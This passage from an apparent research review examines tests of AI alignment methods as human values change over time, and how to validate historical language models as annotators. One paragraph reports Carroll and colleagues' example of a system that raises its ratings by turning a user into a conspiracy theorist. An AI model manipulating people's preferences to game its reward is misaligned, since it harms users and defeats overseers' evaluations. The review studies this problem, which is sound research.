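A forecast of +3 enters the training data as three copies of the comparison in which A wins. The researchers allow at most five copies, so a forecast of +11 enters as five.

Qiu and colleagues also state the forecasting rule as a condition on differences, but the order appears to be off by one. The condition requires the $M$-th difference of the sequence to be zero. With $M = 1$, consecutive choices could not differ, and the forecast would copy the present. The straight-line sequence −1, +1, +3 has first differences of 2, and its second difference is zero. In general, a polynomial of degree $M$ has a zero difference of order $M+1$. Their theorem for the method uses the polynomial, and in a footnote they treat plain re-alignment as extrapolation of order zero, so the condition is probably a misprint.

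Because every recorded choice is +1 or −1, all possible results of these two forecasts are easy to list. Reversing all the signs in a row of the table gives the cases not shown.

| Last three choices | Straight line, one century ahead | Quadratic, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +3 | +11 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +3 | +17 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −5 |

Straight-line extrapolation always favors the response that is currently preferred, so it trains the AI system on today's preferences, only with triple weight on those that have just changed.

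The quadratic sometimes forecasts a reversal, but only when a choice changed and then held for a century. For example, if the 18th-century model prefers a defense of slavery and the 19th- and 20th-century models prefer a condemnation, the forecast for the 22nd century is −5, so the training data contains five copies of a preference for the defense.

Neither forecast can predict a change on a question where the recent centuries agree, mostly because the method records each choice as all or nothing. If it recorded how strongly a model preferred a response, a move from −0.5 to −0.1 would give a straight-line forecast of +0.3, which predicts that the majority view is about to change.

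### The scores

These are the following and prediction scores that Qiu and colleagues report:

| Method | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Prediction, RLHF | Prediction, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-align, continuing | 3.579 | 7.034 | 23.251 | 31.683 |
| Re-align, restarting | 4.275 | 6.913 | 16.841 | 31.336 |
| Straight line, continuing | 0.584 | 6.947 | 5.088 | 31.328 |
| Straight line, restarting | 6.238 | 6.784 | 27.156 | 30.997 |
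| Quadratic, continuing | 2.550 | 6.678 | 18.071 | 30.073 |
| Quadratic, restarting | 6.753 | 6.624 | 29.489 | 29.807 |

DPO with plain re-alignment, which makes no forecast, scored best in both challenges, with 7.034 for following and 31.683 for prediction. Adding a straight-line forecast to DPO gave slightly worse scores, and a quadratic forecast gave worse scores still, as one would expect from forecasts that add little information and sometimes reverse a settled change.

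The low scores with RLHF have another cause, which is that repeated training left some models unable to follow instructions. A round without usable answers scores zero, so a total of 0.584 over eight rounds suggests that nearly every round failed. In PG-Coevolve, neither forecasting method could finish with RLHF. The runs that finished scored between 36.5 and 39.0. The quadratic with DPO came first at 38.959, just ahead of re-alignment with RLHF at 38.645.

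Other methods for repeated re-alignment are designed to protect what a model has already learned. *Beyond Static Models* describes one, continual proximal policy optimization, which reweights the training to balance improvement against stability. Such a method might prevent these breakdowns, but it would have to preserve the model's ability to answer questions without preserving the previous century's values.

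Qiu and colleagues ran all these experiments on their smaller models, which have 8 billion parameters, because they lacked the resources to use larger ones. They call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". DPO beat RLHF in 13 of 15 direct comparisons, but they offer its superiority only as a hypothesis for others to test. The published table also has no margins of error, so a difference of 0.1 between two methods may be due to chance.

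### A model that never updates

The best score for following changes in values amounts to an average similarity of 0.88. Whether that is good depends on what a system would score if it learned nothing from any century. Qiu and colleagues do not report this baseline.

The similarity could be high, because the centuries' models were alike on some groups of questions and cosine similarity is not very sensitive to differences. In the earlier example, two invented centuries with quite different priorities still had a similarity of 0.90. A system with that similarity to every century would score 7.2, more than any method in the table.

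The scores also suggest the same problem. In all six rows, the prediction score with DPO is between 4.50 and 4.57 times the following score. This would happen if each AI system were about equally similar to every century, because each score would then be that similarity multiplied by the number of comparisons it adds up. The ratio is close to 36 to 8, which suggests that the prediction score adds up 36 comparisons (8 + 7 + … + 1). For these methods, the prediction challenge measured almost nothing beyond what the following challenge measured.

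Scoring a system that never updates would provide a baseline and make the other scores easier to interpret. If that system scored 6.8, the best method would have gained 0.234 out of a possible 1.2, or about 20%. If it scored 7.1, every method would have done worse than leaving the system alone. Researchers could also make the similarity measure more sensitive by subtracting each profile's average before comparing. This lowers the similarity of those two invented centuries from 0.90 to −0.80, which better reflects their opposite priorities.

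Keswani and colleagues effectively ran this baseline with real people. For each participant, they trained a separate preference model on one session of choices about kidney patients, then tested it on later sessions without updating it. They looked most closely at the 153 participants who were unstable both in their answers to repeated cases and in the decision rules fitted to each session. For this group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session. The increase for models trained on the second session was not quite statistically significant.

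If participants were equally careless throughout, a model's error would be high but steady. A rising error is a sign that their values changed, although it could also mean that they became more careless over two weeks.

### How far a jury can fall behind

Freedman approaches the same question mathematically for juries. The voting experiment drew its jurors from whole centuries, but developers who collect preferences regularly could use a sliding window. At each time step, they would recruit new annotators, fit their weights and drop jurors who joined too long ago. Freedman derives a limit on how far such a jury's values can be from the current population's.

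The limit requires a measure of distance between two groups. Because votes depend only on rankings, Freedman keeps only the direction of each juror's weights. Each person becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, where people with exactly opposite values are 2 apart. The distance between two groups is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move to match the other. If the population moves at most $\delta$ per time step and jurors serve for $L$ steps, then

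$$\text{distance} \le \text{estimation} + \text{sampling} + \frac{(L-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The last term is staleness, or how far the jury lags behind the current population. The newest jurors come from the current population, and those recruited a step earlier come from one at most $\delta$ away. With a window of five steps and drift of 0.1 a step, the five groups are at most 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 behind, so the jury is at most 0.2 behind on average. For a single person, 0.2 is a turn of about 11 degrees. A jury that nobody ever renewed could be 0.5 behind after five steps and 1.0 after ten.

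The sampling term accounts for the chance that a limited number of jurors misrepresents the population they came from. With six dimensions, as in Freedman's simulation, the expected error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of jurors. Doubling the jury cuts the term by only about 13%, and halving the term takes 32 times as many jurors. This is a worst-case rate, and a population whose values fall into a few tight clusters may need far fewer jurors.

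A longer window adds jurors but makes them staler. Suppose that with a window of five steps, the sampling term is 0.50 and the staleness term is 0.20, for a total of 0.70. Doubling the window reduces sampling to 0.44 but raises staleness to 0.45, for a total of 0.89. A window of two steps gives 0.60 and 0.05, for a total of 0.65. When additional jurors help this little, a short window is better.

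The estimation term is the average distance between jurors' fitted and true directions. It depends on how many comparisons each juror makes and how informative those comparisons are, and adding jurors does not reduce it.

The bound does not cover any new concern that the fixed dimensions cannot express, because Freedman defines a person's true direction as the best approximation within those dimensions.

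The bound also limits the distance between values, not the chance of a wrong decision. If a jury of 30 splits 16 to 14, for example, a tiny shift can change the winner.

To use the formula, developers also need a value for $\delta$. They could estimate it by comparing the jurors recruited in successive steps, but two samples would differ by chance even if the population had not changed. The sampling error is so large that this comparison could greatly overstate the drift.

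### When the AI system changes its annotators

Freedman's bound takes the population's drift as given, but an AI system may slow that drift. The model by Tomašev and colleagues can be used to calculate how much.

Besides the mutual pull between a user's values and the assistant's picture of them, the model includes social conditions that favor certain values and move at a steady speed. At each step, the user's values close a fraction $w$ of their gap to what the conditions favor and a fraction $\alpha$ of their gap to the picture, while the picture closes a fraction $\lambda$ of its gap to the user's values. Leaving out friends and random variation, everything eventually moves at the same speed as the conditions. The picture then trails the user by $1/\lambda$ steps, and the user trails the conditions by

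$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

steps. The first two rows below use Tomašev and colleagues' default values for $w$ (0.05) and $\lambda$, without and with the assistant's influence at its default strength.

| Influence $\alpha$ | Update rate $\lambda$ | Assistant behind user | User behind conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 steps | 40 steps |
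| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 220 steps |

The assistant doubles the user's lag at its default settings, and a more influential assistant quadruples it. In the first three rows, the assistant is equally close to the user, so a test of how closely the assistant follows the user would give all three the same score.

An assistant that never updates is even worse, because the lag grows without limit. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the user moves a third as fast as the conditions and falls further behind at every step.

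Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in conditions. After a very large change, users with a weakly influential assistant recovered quickly, while those with a strongly influential assistant stayed badly adapted and kept using it heavily because it still matched their outdated values. All of these results depend on assumed values for $\alpha$, and nobody has measured the long-term influence of a personal assistant.

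In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues used language models to simulate 100 users. They gave the users opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and told them how far to trust an AI authority. The authority read everyone's opinions and reported a combined view, and the users revised their own. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme of the scale. In a run about the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and were close together after 200 rounds.

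This shows that the loop can remove disagreement among language models told to trust an authority. Real people also encounter evidence from outside the loop, and the researchers want future simulations to include it.

An AI system may even get higher ratings by changing people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. It convinces him, and he rates each later one +100. By the third step the total is +100, which is more than the system could have got by leaving him alone. A system trained to maximize Bob's ratings over three steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Retraining it on his new preferences does not help, because he now wants to see conspiracy theories. In a test with fixed annotators, this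 behavior would never raise the system's ratings, so the test could not reveal it.

Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against a person's "natural evolution", meaning how the person's preferences would have changed if the system had always done nothing. In a simulation, researchers can run this comparison. For PG-Coevolve, they could repeat the run without step 3, in which the simulated human learns from the AI system, and see how the score changes. The published results do not include such a run, so it is unclear whether a score of 38.959 means the AI system helped, did harm or made no difference.

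In PG-Coevolve's printed pseudocode, the alignment method learns from each century's historical model and never from the simulated human that the AI system has been influencing. If the code works the same way, PG-Coevolve also leaves out the feedback that makes lock-in self-reinforcing, in which the AI influences people's preferences and then learns from them.

The gap matters particularly for the forecasting methods. Qiu and colleagues argue that forecasting avoids lock-in because it predicts what human values would have been without the AI's intervention. That is true of forecasts made from historical records that AI has not influenced, but developers of a widely used system would have to forecast from the preferences of people who already use it. A version of the challenge that trained the AI system on the simulated human's choices would show how much this weakens the method.

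Even a perfect forecast of how people would change without the system may not be the right target. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change, and find fault with all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so restrictive that the best action is often to do nothing. Judging a system by how people would have changed without it rules out some manipulation, but it also rules out helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone.

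## Checking simulated people against the record

Any test on changing values depends on whether the simulated annotators judge as people of their period would have. When the annotators are language models, researchers can check this in stages. The early checks are easy to run and test for obvious faults, such as knowledge of later events. The later ones compare the annotators with what people of the time wrote, did or told pollsters, but there is little such evidence for most of history.

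Much of the material for these checks comes from *Chronologic*, a benchmark that Underwood and six co-authors published in September 2026. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and test how well a language model represents that century.

### Later knowledge and wrong dates

A researcher would first test whether the model contains information that nobody in the period could have had. Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at events from the New York Times feature "On This Day", and Luo and colleagues built a larger test from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The model processes a sentence that describes an event and gives its year, and the researchers measure surprise as how improbable the sentence is under the model, in bits per byte. A value of 1 means that the model gave each character a probability of about one half. For period-trained models,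 surprise rises around the cutoff and stays higher afterwards. If surprise stays flat across the cutoff, as they found for a modern Llama model, that is a sign that the model fails the test.

Averages can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to describe the events. Talkie's conversational version gave correct information about 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. TimeCapsule gave no correct information about later events, but it is a weak model and did so for only 0.5% of the earlier ones. *Chronologic* adds 62 questions that reward a model for admitting ignorance. One asks, from the viewpoint of an American radio engineer in 1924, about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so a model that praises its compact size fails.

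Hindsight is harder to detect than a fact from a later period. Another question was how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have compared large smooth-bore guns with the new rifled ones. GPT-4o answered that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", but an engineer in 1861 could not be sure that it would. The answer scored 16 out of 100, probably in part because of this phrase. A simulated cohort from 1910 would have the same fault if all its members treated votes for women as inevitable.

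The next check is whether the model represents the intended year. When Breen asked Talkie the year, its typical answer was about 70 years too early. *Chronologic* found the opposite error. Its questions name a year, and a program trained on 66,000 dated passages estimates when the answers were written. The program dated answers from Talkie's conversational version about 13 years too late on average, perhaps because more of the model's training text comes from the end of the century. The two results are compatible because Breen's question gave no date. Researchers need to check a cohort's date with the same prompt they will use to collect its judgments. They also need many answers, since the program is off by about 17 years on a single passage, even a genuine one.

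### Modern attitudes in old language

Text can seem to come from the right year and still contain modern ideas. In an example from *Chronologic*, an 1888 medical textbook calls the heartbeat "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern language model calls it "the primary driver". All of these words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960, and it allows for other causes, while "the real cause" implies there is only one. Moral language can change in the same way. A response about a husband's duties could use only Victorian words and still assume that the purpose of marriage is personal fulfillment.

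The opposite fault is caricature. Recent models make female characters excessively pious, for example. In *Chronologic*, the models also put "thee" and "thou" into the dialogue of 19th-century novels where the words don't belong. Underwood's team noticed this by reading the answers and does not say how common it is. They also warn that a model asked for a "Victorian" opinion will produce stilted references to propriety, although people in 1876 differed from each other as much as people do now.

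Caricature exaggerates how much values have changed, so researchers can look for it by asking questions on which opinion has hardly moved. A cohort from 1950 should answer these much as a present-day cohort does. The models that Saha and colleagues prompted with a year often failed this kind of check.

### How Chronologic scores a model

The benchmark has 359 questions that involve filling a gap in a passage, 273 that ask for a short piece of writing or dialogue, and 234 that test knowledge and inference. Each question includes a description of its context. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu's own answer credits Indians, who founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One wrong answer is just as authentic,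 but it comes from an 1882 colonial government report and credits Macaulay.

Underwood's team began with randomly chosen books and dropped well-known authors, whose words a model might have memorized. They then added books that a random choice would miss, including the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. To check for memorization, they had four models fill in obscure names missing from 60 passages, and the models failed all 240 times.

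There are two ways to score a model. The first uses the probabilities it assigns to the authentic answer and to three to seven wrong ones. Talkie's base version did best, favoring the authentic answer on 40% of the gap-filling questions, 25% of the writing questions and 44% of the knowledge questions. A model of the same design trained on modern web text reached 18%, 14% and 34%, so the old text evidently makes the difference. Some modern models did worse than random guessing on the longer answers because they assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers in modern-sounding prose than to the authentic ones.

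For the second score, the model writes its own answer and a Claude model judges it. On 520 of the questions, the answer passes if the judge finds it at least as good as the authentic one. The other 346, which include all the writing questions, are scored on a finer scale. The judge compares the new answer with each of the reference answers, both authentic and wrong, and a Bradley–Terry model estimates each answer's strength from the wins and losses. An answer as strong as the average authentic one gets 90 points. On the question about guns, the authentic answers had an average strength of 2.9, while GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.7 and got 16 points.

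| Model | Filling gaps | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, further trained on period examples | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

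The best writing score, 71.7, is well below 90, but the size of that gap depends partly on the team's choice of 90, which was meant to make the scale comparable with the other questions. Without that choice, authentic answers would have scored between 33 and 65. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret. In a check with six human readers, a 10-point lead meant that a reader would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time. By that rule, readers would prefer GPT-5.6 to Talkie about 69% of the time, and the 0.3-point difference between the top two models is negligible.

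### Which score matters for an annotator

The two scores disagree because they measure different abilities. A high probability score shows that a model has absorbed how people of the period wrote, but it doesn't require the model to understand instructions, as free answers do. Talkie's 6.3 on gap-filling suggests that it often did not understand the question, while the reasoning models could think at length before answering. A high score for free answers shows only that a model can produce one suitable answer, not that it can estimate how probable a given passage was in 1880. The two rankings also cover mostly different models, since commercial developers seldom reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the first score.

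An annotator chooses between responses that somebody else has written. The probability score is closer to this task, though what people were likely to write is not always what they approved of. Talkie's score is also low in absolute terms, despite its lead. It was right 25% of the time on the writing questions, while guessing would be right 12–25% of the time with four to eight options per question. Underwood's team says that no model has yet scored high enough on this measure to be a firm basis for research.

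The result most relevant to annotators is from a side experiment in which the team paired each answer that had scored below 50 with the authentic answer, then asked the model that wrote the low-scoring answer to choose between them. The reasoning models picked the authentic answer 71–84% of the time. They can therefore recognize a period answer better than they can write one, which favors using them as judges. But they were judging whether an answer fitted its context, and a reader can recognize a typical Quaker view of war without sharing it. A simulated Quaker, however, has to prefer the response that a Quaker would have preferred.

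Pairs of authentic opinions would test this more directly. A model playing Basu should prefer his account of Indian education to the colonial report's, and a model playing a member of the 1882 commission should prefer the report's. Researchers could count how often the choice changes correctly with the role. *Chronologic* contains a rougher version of this test, in which GPT-5.4 answered the questions with their contexts shuffled. Its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on the writing questions, so the contexts do guide the model. Even so, GPT-5.4 with the wrong contexts beat GPT-4.1 with the right ones. Much of a good score evidently reflects general ability, and a strong model could do well while making little use of the role it was given.

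### Disagreement and wording

Members of a cohort also have to disagree with each other as much as real people did. *Chronologic* includes a question about the fate of the soul after death, with several answers from period texts. One answer, from a 1903 theosophical magazine, is that the personality retreats into a germ within the body, from which another body may grow. Other writers held that a person's character at the moment of death decides the soul's fate, or that immortality comes through an earthly resurrection. If every member of a 1903 cohort gives the same vaguely Christian answer, the cohort fails the check, even if that answer was the most common at the time.

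Another failure is an answer that depends on how the researcher phrases the question. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) had Talkie complete sentences about moral questions for an experiment on how living people see the past. When the sentence began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", Talkie treated it as being about childbirth, and the researchers had to add "deliberately". When they asked for a reason with the word "because", Talkie repeated its verdict, and it gave real reasons only after they changed the wording to "The reason is that". In a table of results, these failures of comprehension would look like opinions.

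They also sampled each answer 25 times. Talkie gave answers on both sides of euthanasia and spanking children, so a single answer would have been misleading. GPT-5.5, their modern comparison, declined to take a side in 94 of 300 attempts, so they forced it to choose. A researcher who compares a historical cohort with a present-day one should report any such difference in treatment, because the forced answers may not be comparable with the free ones.

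The style of a prompt can change the period a model simulates. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen asked Talkie for poems. A request that capitalized "Discoveries" in the old-fashioned way produced Victorian verse, and a more modern request produced something closer to the 1920s. In an alignment test, the candidate responses are part of the prompt, so their style may influence which decade the annotator represents. Researchers can write each response in two or three period styles and check whether the annotator still makes the same choices.

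### Polls, and what came before them

A cohort that passes these checks can then be compared with outside evidence. The most direct evidence is polls, which in the United States begin with Gallup's first questions in 1935.

Many old poll questions are unsuitable for comparing values. Yakura and colleagues screened about 420 candidate questions, most of them from Gallup's archive, along with 44 from the General Social Survey, and kept 12 in all. They excluded a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer because the answers depend on medical knowledge. They also excluded one about whether people had been to church in the past week because it measures what people did rather than whether they thought it right. They had to change a question about "the birth control movement" to one about married couples limiting the number of their children, which readers in any period can understand.

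Eight of the 12 questions came from Gallup, and on five of these Talkie took the same side as the majority in the earliest available poll. Coin flips would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. It isn't strong evidence against that either, because all the polls postdate Talkie's text, some by more than thirty years, and opinion may have changed in between. The comparison also counts a match equally whether the majority was 51% or 90%. The versions of Ranke-4B with cutoffs in 1939 and 1946 overlap with the first polls and would allow a closer comparison, although much of their text may be older.

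Before the mid-1930s, researchers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence:

- **Writing kept out of the training data.** *Chronologic* works this way. Yakura and colleagues suggest a version for individuals, in which researchers train a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and test it on what that person wrote later.
- **Records of behavior.** Psychologists have long used marriage, divorce and crime records to infer values. But a low divorce rate in 1850 may show only that divorce was expensive or illegal.
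- **Occupations and other social facts.** A 2026 conference paper, *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, examines how models represent the American labor force from 1850 to 2024, which reaches 85 years further back than Gallup. Such work can reveal a cohort with too many physicians and too few farm workers, but it can't show what the farm workers thought.
- **Measures of the language in old texts.** Martins and Baumard (2022), in *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences*, point out that the standard word-counting tool for psychological traits was validated on modern participants. A word that signals affection now may have been a formality in 1750.

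A simulated cohort's agreement with one of these sources could be a coincidence or a shared bias. Agreement with several sources that have different biases is more convincing, for example if the cohort's views on debt match both the sermons and the court cases of its time.

### Whose writing survives

The idea of using period-trained models in place of people comes from psychology. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using such models as research participants, which they call "faux individuals". One of their examples, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, is comparing how Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games. Varnum and colleagues warn that surviving texts probably do not come from a representative sample of the population.

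In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum explained that the historical record leans toward the educated elite. For most of history nobody could write. Where writing existed, few people knew how, and even fewer wrote something that has survived. Varnum suggested two imperfect remedies. Researchers could adjust a model's answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today, and they could compare the answers with other historical records.

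The first remedy is weak when most people left no writing. Suppose 10% of a population left writing, and 80% of the writers opposed easier divorce. With no information about the rest, opposition in the whole population could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Adjusting for class narrows this range only by assuming that the classes differed then as they do now, and whether such differences have changed is part of what research on changing values studies.

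Libraries and developers narrow the record further when they decide what to keep, scan and train on. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard's book collection. Only 0.07% comes from the proceedings of London's Old Bailey court, one of the few sources in that text for the speech of ordinary people. Even literate people left much unwritten. The subtitle of Breen's essay on the custom of knocking on wood begins "Most of human nature is never written down".

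Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that historical language models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. He arranges possible conclusions on a "validity ladder" of textual, discursive and population-level claims, each of which needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. For divorce, a textual claim might be that surviving sermons condemn it, a discursive claim that public debate treated it as a threat to the family, and a population-level claim that most people disapproved.

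People who build or use these models largely agree. Göttlich and colleagues, who built Ranke-4B, describe condensed "historically contingent archives" that may reproduce colonial hierarchies. Yakura and colleagues state that interacting with such a model does not establish what the population of its period believed. Breen is enthusiastic about the field but rejects the idea of chatting with Abraham Lincoln, because a model has no special access to the inner lives of the people whose words it learned from. He would use the models to explore a period's "mental furniture", historians' term for the assumptions, authorities and vocabulary that shaped what people could think.

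How much this selection matters depends on the alignment test. A cohort that represents published opinion in 1850 may be good enough to test whether a method can follow change, provided it is labeled as published opinion. In a test of prediction, selection can create a trend that never happened. Suppose 20% of the elite and 60% of everyone else favor a reform, and neither figure changes for a century. If literacy spreads and the elite's share of the surviving text falls from 90% to 50%, support in print rises from 24% to 40%. A method that extrapolated this rise would predict growing support for the reform, although neither group had changed its views.

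### Four requirements

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for drawing valid conclusions from an experiment with a period-trained model. They wrote them for studies in which living people talk to the model, but the requirements carry over to annotators with little change:

- **Historical grounding.** Researchers should state what texts the model learned from, where the texts end and whom the model is meant to represent. They should also give the date of any outside evidence used as a check.
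- **Temporal integrity.** The cutoff has to hold for the whole system, including prompts, search tools and safety filters. Asking the model whether it knows anything later, or telling it to stay in period, proves nothing.
- **Interaction specification.** Researchers should record how they chose the prompts and answers, and what they fixed in advance. Otherwise they may create the contrast between periods themselves and then report it as a finding.
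- **Comparative attribution.** A historical model differs from a modern one in size, style, ability and readiness to refuse, as well as in its cutoff. Any difference in results belongs to the whole package unless the comparison rules out the other causes.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If a 1930 cohort built from Talkie and a 2026 cohort built from GPT-5.5 disagree, some of the disagreement may come from Talkie's weaker comprehension. Talkie's twin, trained on modern web text, is a better comparison because it has the same architecture and training budget. Disagreement between the twins is more likely to come from their different training text, although web pages differ from books and newspapers in more than their date.

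### What a paper should report

A paper that uses simulated historical annotators should report:

- the population they are meant to represent, in words as narrow as "published opinion in Britain, 1830–1850" where that is what the texts support;
- how the training text is spread over time and kinds of source, and every point at which a modern model rewrote, selected or judged it;
- how many events the model knows from before and after its cutoff, side by side;
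- the period its answers appear to come from, under the prompts used to collect judgments;
- its answers to questions on which opinion has hardly changed, next to those of a matched modern model;
- how much members of a cohort disagree, and how often one member's choice changes when the responses are reordered or reworded;
- all the prompts tried, including those the researchers dropped, and how they chose the final ones;
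- the outside evidence, its date, and how much agreement chance alone would produce.

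## What simulated change can show about real moral change

Even if simulated annotators for 1550, 1950 and 2026 passed every check, a test on them would cover only past change. Developers want to know how a method will handle the values of 2050 or 2100, and the results apply to those values only to the extent that future moral change resembles the simulated change.

### The past as a stand-in for the future

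The mathematics supports Freedman's use of an earlier population in place of a later one. The fitting program receives pairs of responses, their scores on each dimension and the annotator's choices, but no date. If 20 choices are enough to find the weights of people who care a lot about authority, they are enough whether those people lived in 1550 or will live in 2150.

The argument therefore holds for whether developers can refit weights cheaply, but it doesn't cover the preparation of the test, which relies on hindsight. The model that wrote Freedman's calibration responses was told to include positions that people had plausibly held between the 16th and 21st centuries, so every annotator chose among answers that already included the views of the other periods. A developer today cannot ask a model for the positions people will hold between now and 2500.

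Hindsight makes a large difference when there is room for only a few questions. If the original data contains 100 questions and values are about to shift on five of them, a developer who picks ten at random has a 58% chance of missing all five, while a researcher looking back can include every one. Freedman hopes to replace hand-picking with active learning, in which a program chooses the questions that would reveal most about the new population's weights. This should help, but the program can only choose among questions written before the shift.

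A fairer test would hide the later period from the designer. For example, a period-trained model with a cutoff of 1913 could propose the questions and responses, and researchers could learn the dimensions from annotators of that time before bringing in annotators from 1946.

The symmetry also has an exception that makes the past more useful, because some concerns have faded. Living people hardly disagree about witchcraft, so dimensions learned from their choices may not capture what a 16th-century annotator felt about it. A concern that people have dropped can therefore stand in for one they have not yet acquired. The workshop version of Freedman's paper came close to testing this, because its dimensions came from living people and its historical jurors from period-trained models. The jurors' weights mostly collapsed onto one dimension. A lack of diversity may explain this, but the modern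 dimensions may also have failed to capture what the jurors disagreed about.

### Whether the dimensions hold over time

Freedman assumes that the six moral foundations also describe differences between periods. Psychologists found the foundations to be distinct in 25 present-day populations, which gives the assumption some support, since concerns that appear in 25 populations are unlikely to be peculiar to one. But all 25 belong to the same period, and psychologists wrote the questionnaire for people living in it.

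The assumption requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same answers reflect the same underlying concern in every group or year. Researchers can test this over time by asking people the same questions years apart and checking whether answers to the same items still correlate, but they can't do this for 1550.

If invariance fails, the fitted weights will be wrong even when the annotators answer honestly. Suppose an annotator's concern for others has a care weight of 1 in both 1950 and 2020, but mocking a colleague counts as harm only in 2020. Two responses differ only in that one condemns the mockery, and present-day raters score that condemnation at +2 for care. The 1950 annotator picks either response with equal probability, while the 2020 annotator picks the condemnation 88% of the time. Because the program holds the ratings fixed, its estimate of the care weight rises from 0 in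 1950 to 1 in 2020. A juror fitted to that 1950 data would then be indifferent to a man left injured by the road, although people in 1950 were not. More questions would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) cites research showing that harm-related concepts such as bullying have broadened in meaning over time.

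Indirect evidence also supports stable dimensions. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, studied two centuries of English books using word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. They began with words that psychologists associate with five moral foundations, an older version of the scheme. They removed one word at a time and had a program assign it to one of ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. The program was right 64% of the time, averaged over the decades from 1800 to 1999, compared with 10% for guessing, and its accuracy varied little from decade to decade.

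The vocabulary of modern moral psychology therefore formed recognizable groups in 19th-century English too. This doesn't show that people then linked the concerns as people do now. The older scheme also has a single foundation for fairness, while the MFQ-2 separates equality from proportionality. Those two move in opposite directions in Freedman's cohorts, so the evidence doesn't cover the distinction that matters most for the simulation.

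### Concepts that nobody had yet

Qiu and colleagues call the emergence of novel concepts a "foundational challenge" for learning moral progress from data. They argue that extending a trend in an existing concern is relatively easy, but that new concepts seem to have been a primary force in past progress.

With GPT-4's help, Qiu and colleagues removed questions from ProgressGym that involved a relatively new term or required knowledge of a particular time. This is sensible, because a 13th-century model has to be able to answer the questions. But it also removes the questions on which a new concept would make the most difference, so two centuries can look more alike than they were.

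A fixed set of dimensions may be able to express a new moral judgment once people have reached it, because new concepts can rest on old concerns. Sexual harassment, for instance, involves harm and unequal treatment, which the MFQ-2 covers under care and equality. But a simulation using these dimensions would still get the timing wrong. A simulated juror from 1950 with a high care weight would prefer a response condemning harassment, because modern raters score that response highly on care. Many real people in 1950 cared about others just as much but did not yet see harassment as a distinct wrong.

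Simulation can't reveal which new concepts will appear, but it can test whether a method detects one when it does. A researcher could give every response a property that annotators ignore for the first 50 steps and weigh heavily afterwards. A method with fixed dimensions should then predict the annotators' choices less accurately, and refitting the weights should not restore its accuracy. Developers could treat that pattern as a sign that the method needs to learn new dimensions.

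As another remedy, Qiu and colleagues suggest having AI systems reason about moral philosophy to arrive at concepts that no historical trend contains. Researchers could test this by asking a model trained on texts from a past period to criticize the practices of that period. They would need to rule out leakage carefully, because a model that has seen later arguments could simply repeat them.

### New people or changed minds

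Generational replacement and persuasion can change a population's values by the same amount. Suppose 30% of a population supports a reform, as do 70% of the young people about to join it. Once newcomers have replaced a typical fifth of the population, support is

$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 38\%,$$

although nobody has changed their mind. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, using "cohort" for people born in the same years. Persuasion could produce the same figure. If nobody is replaced and 8 of every 70 opponents come to support the reform, support also reaches 38%.

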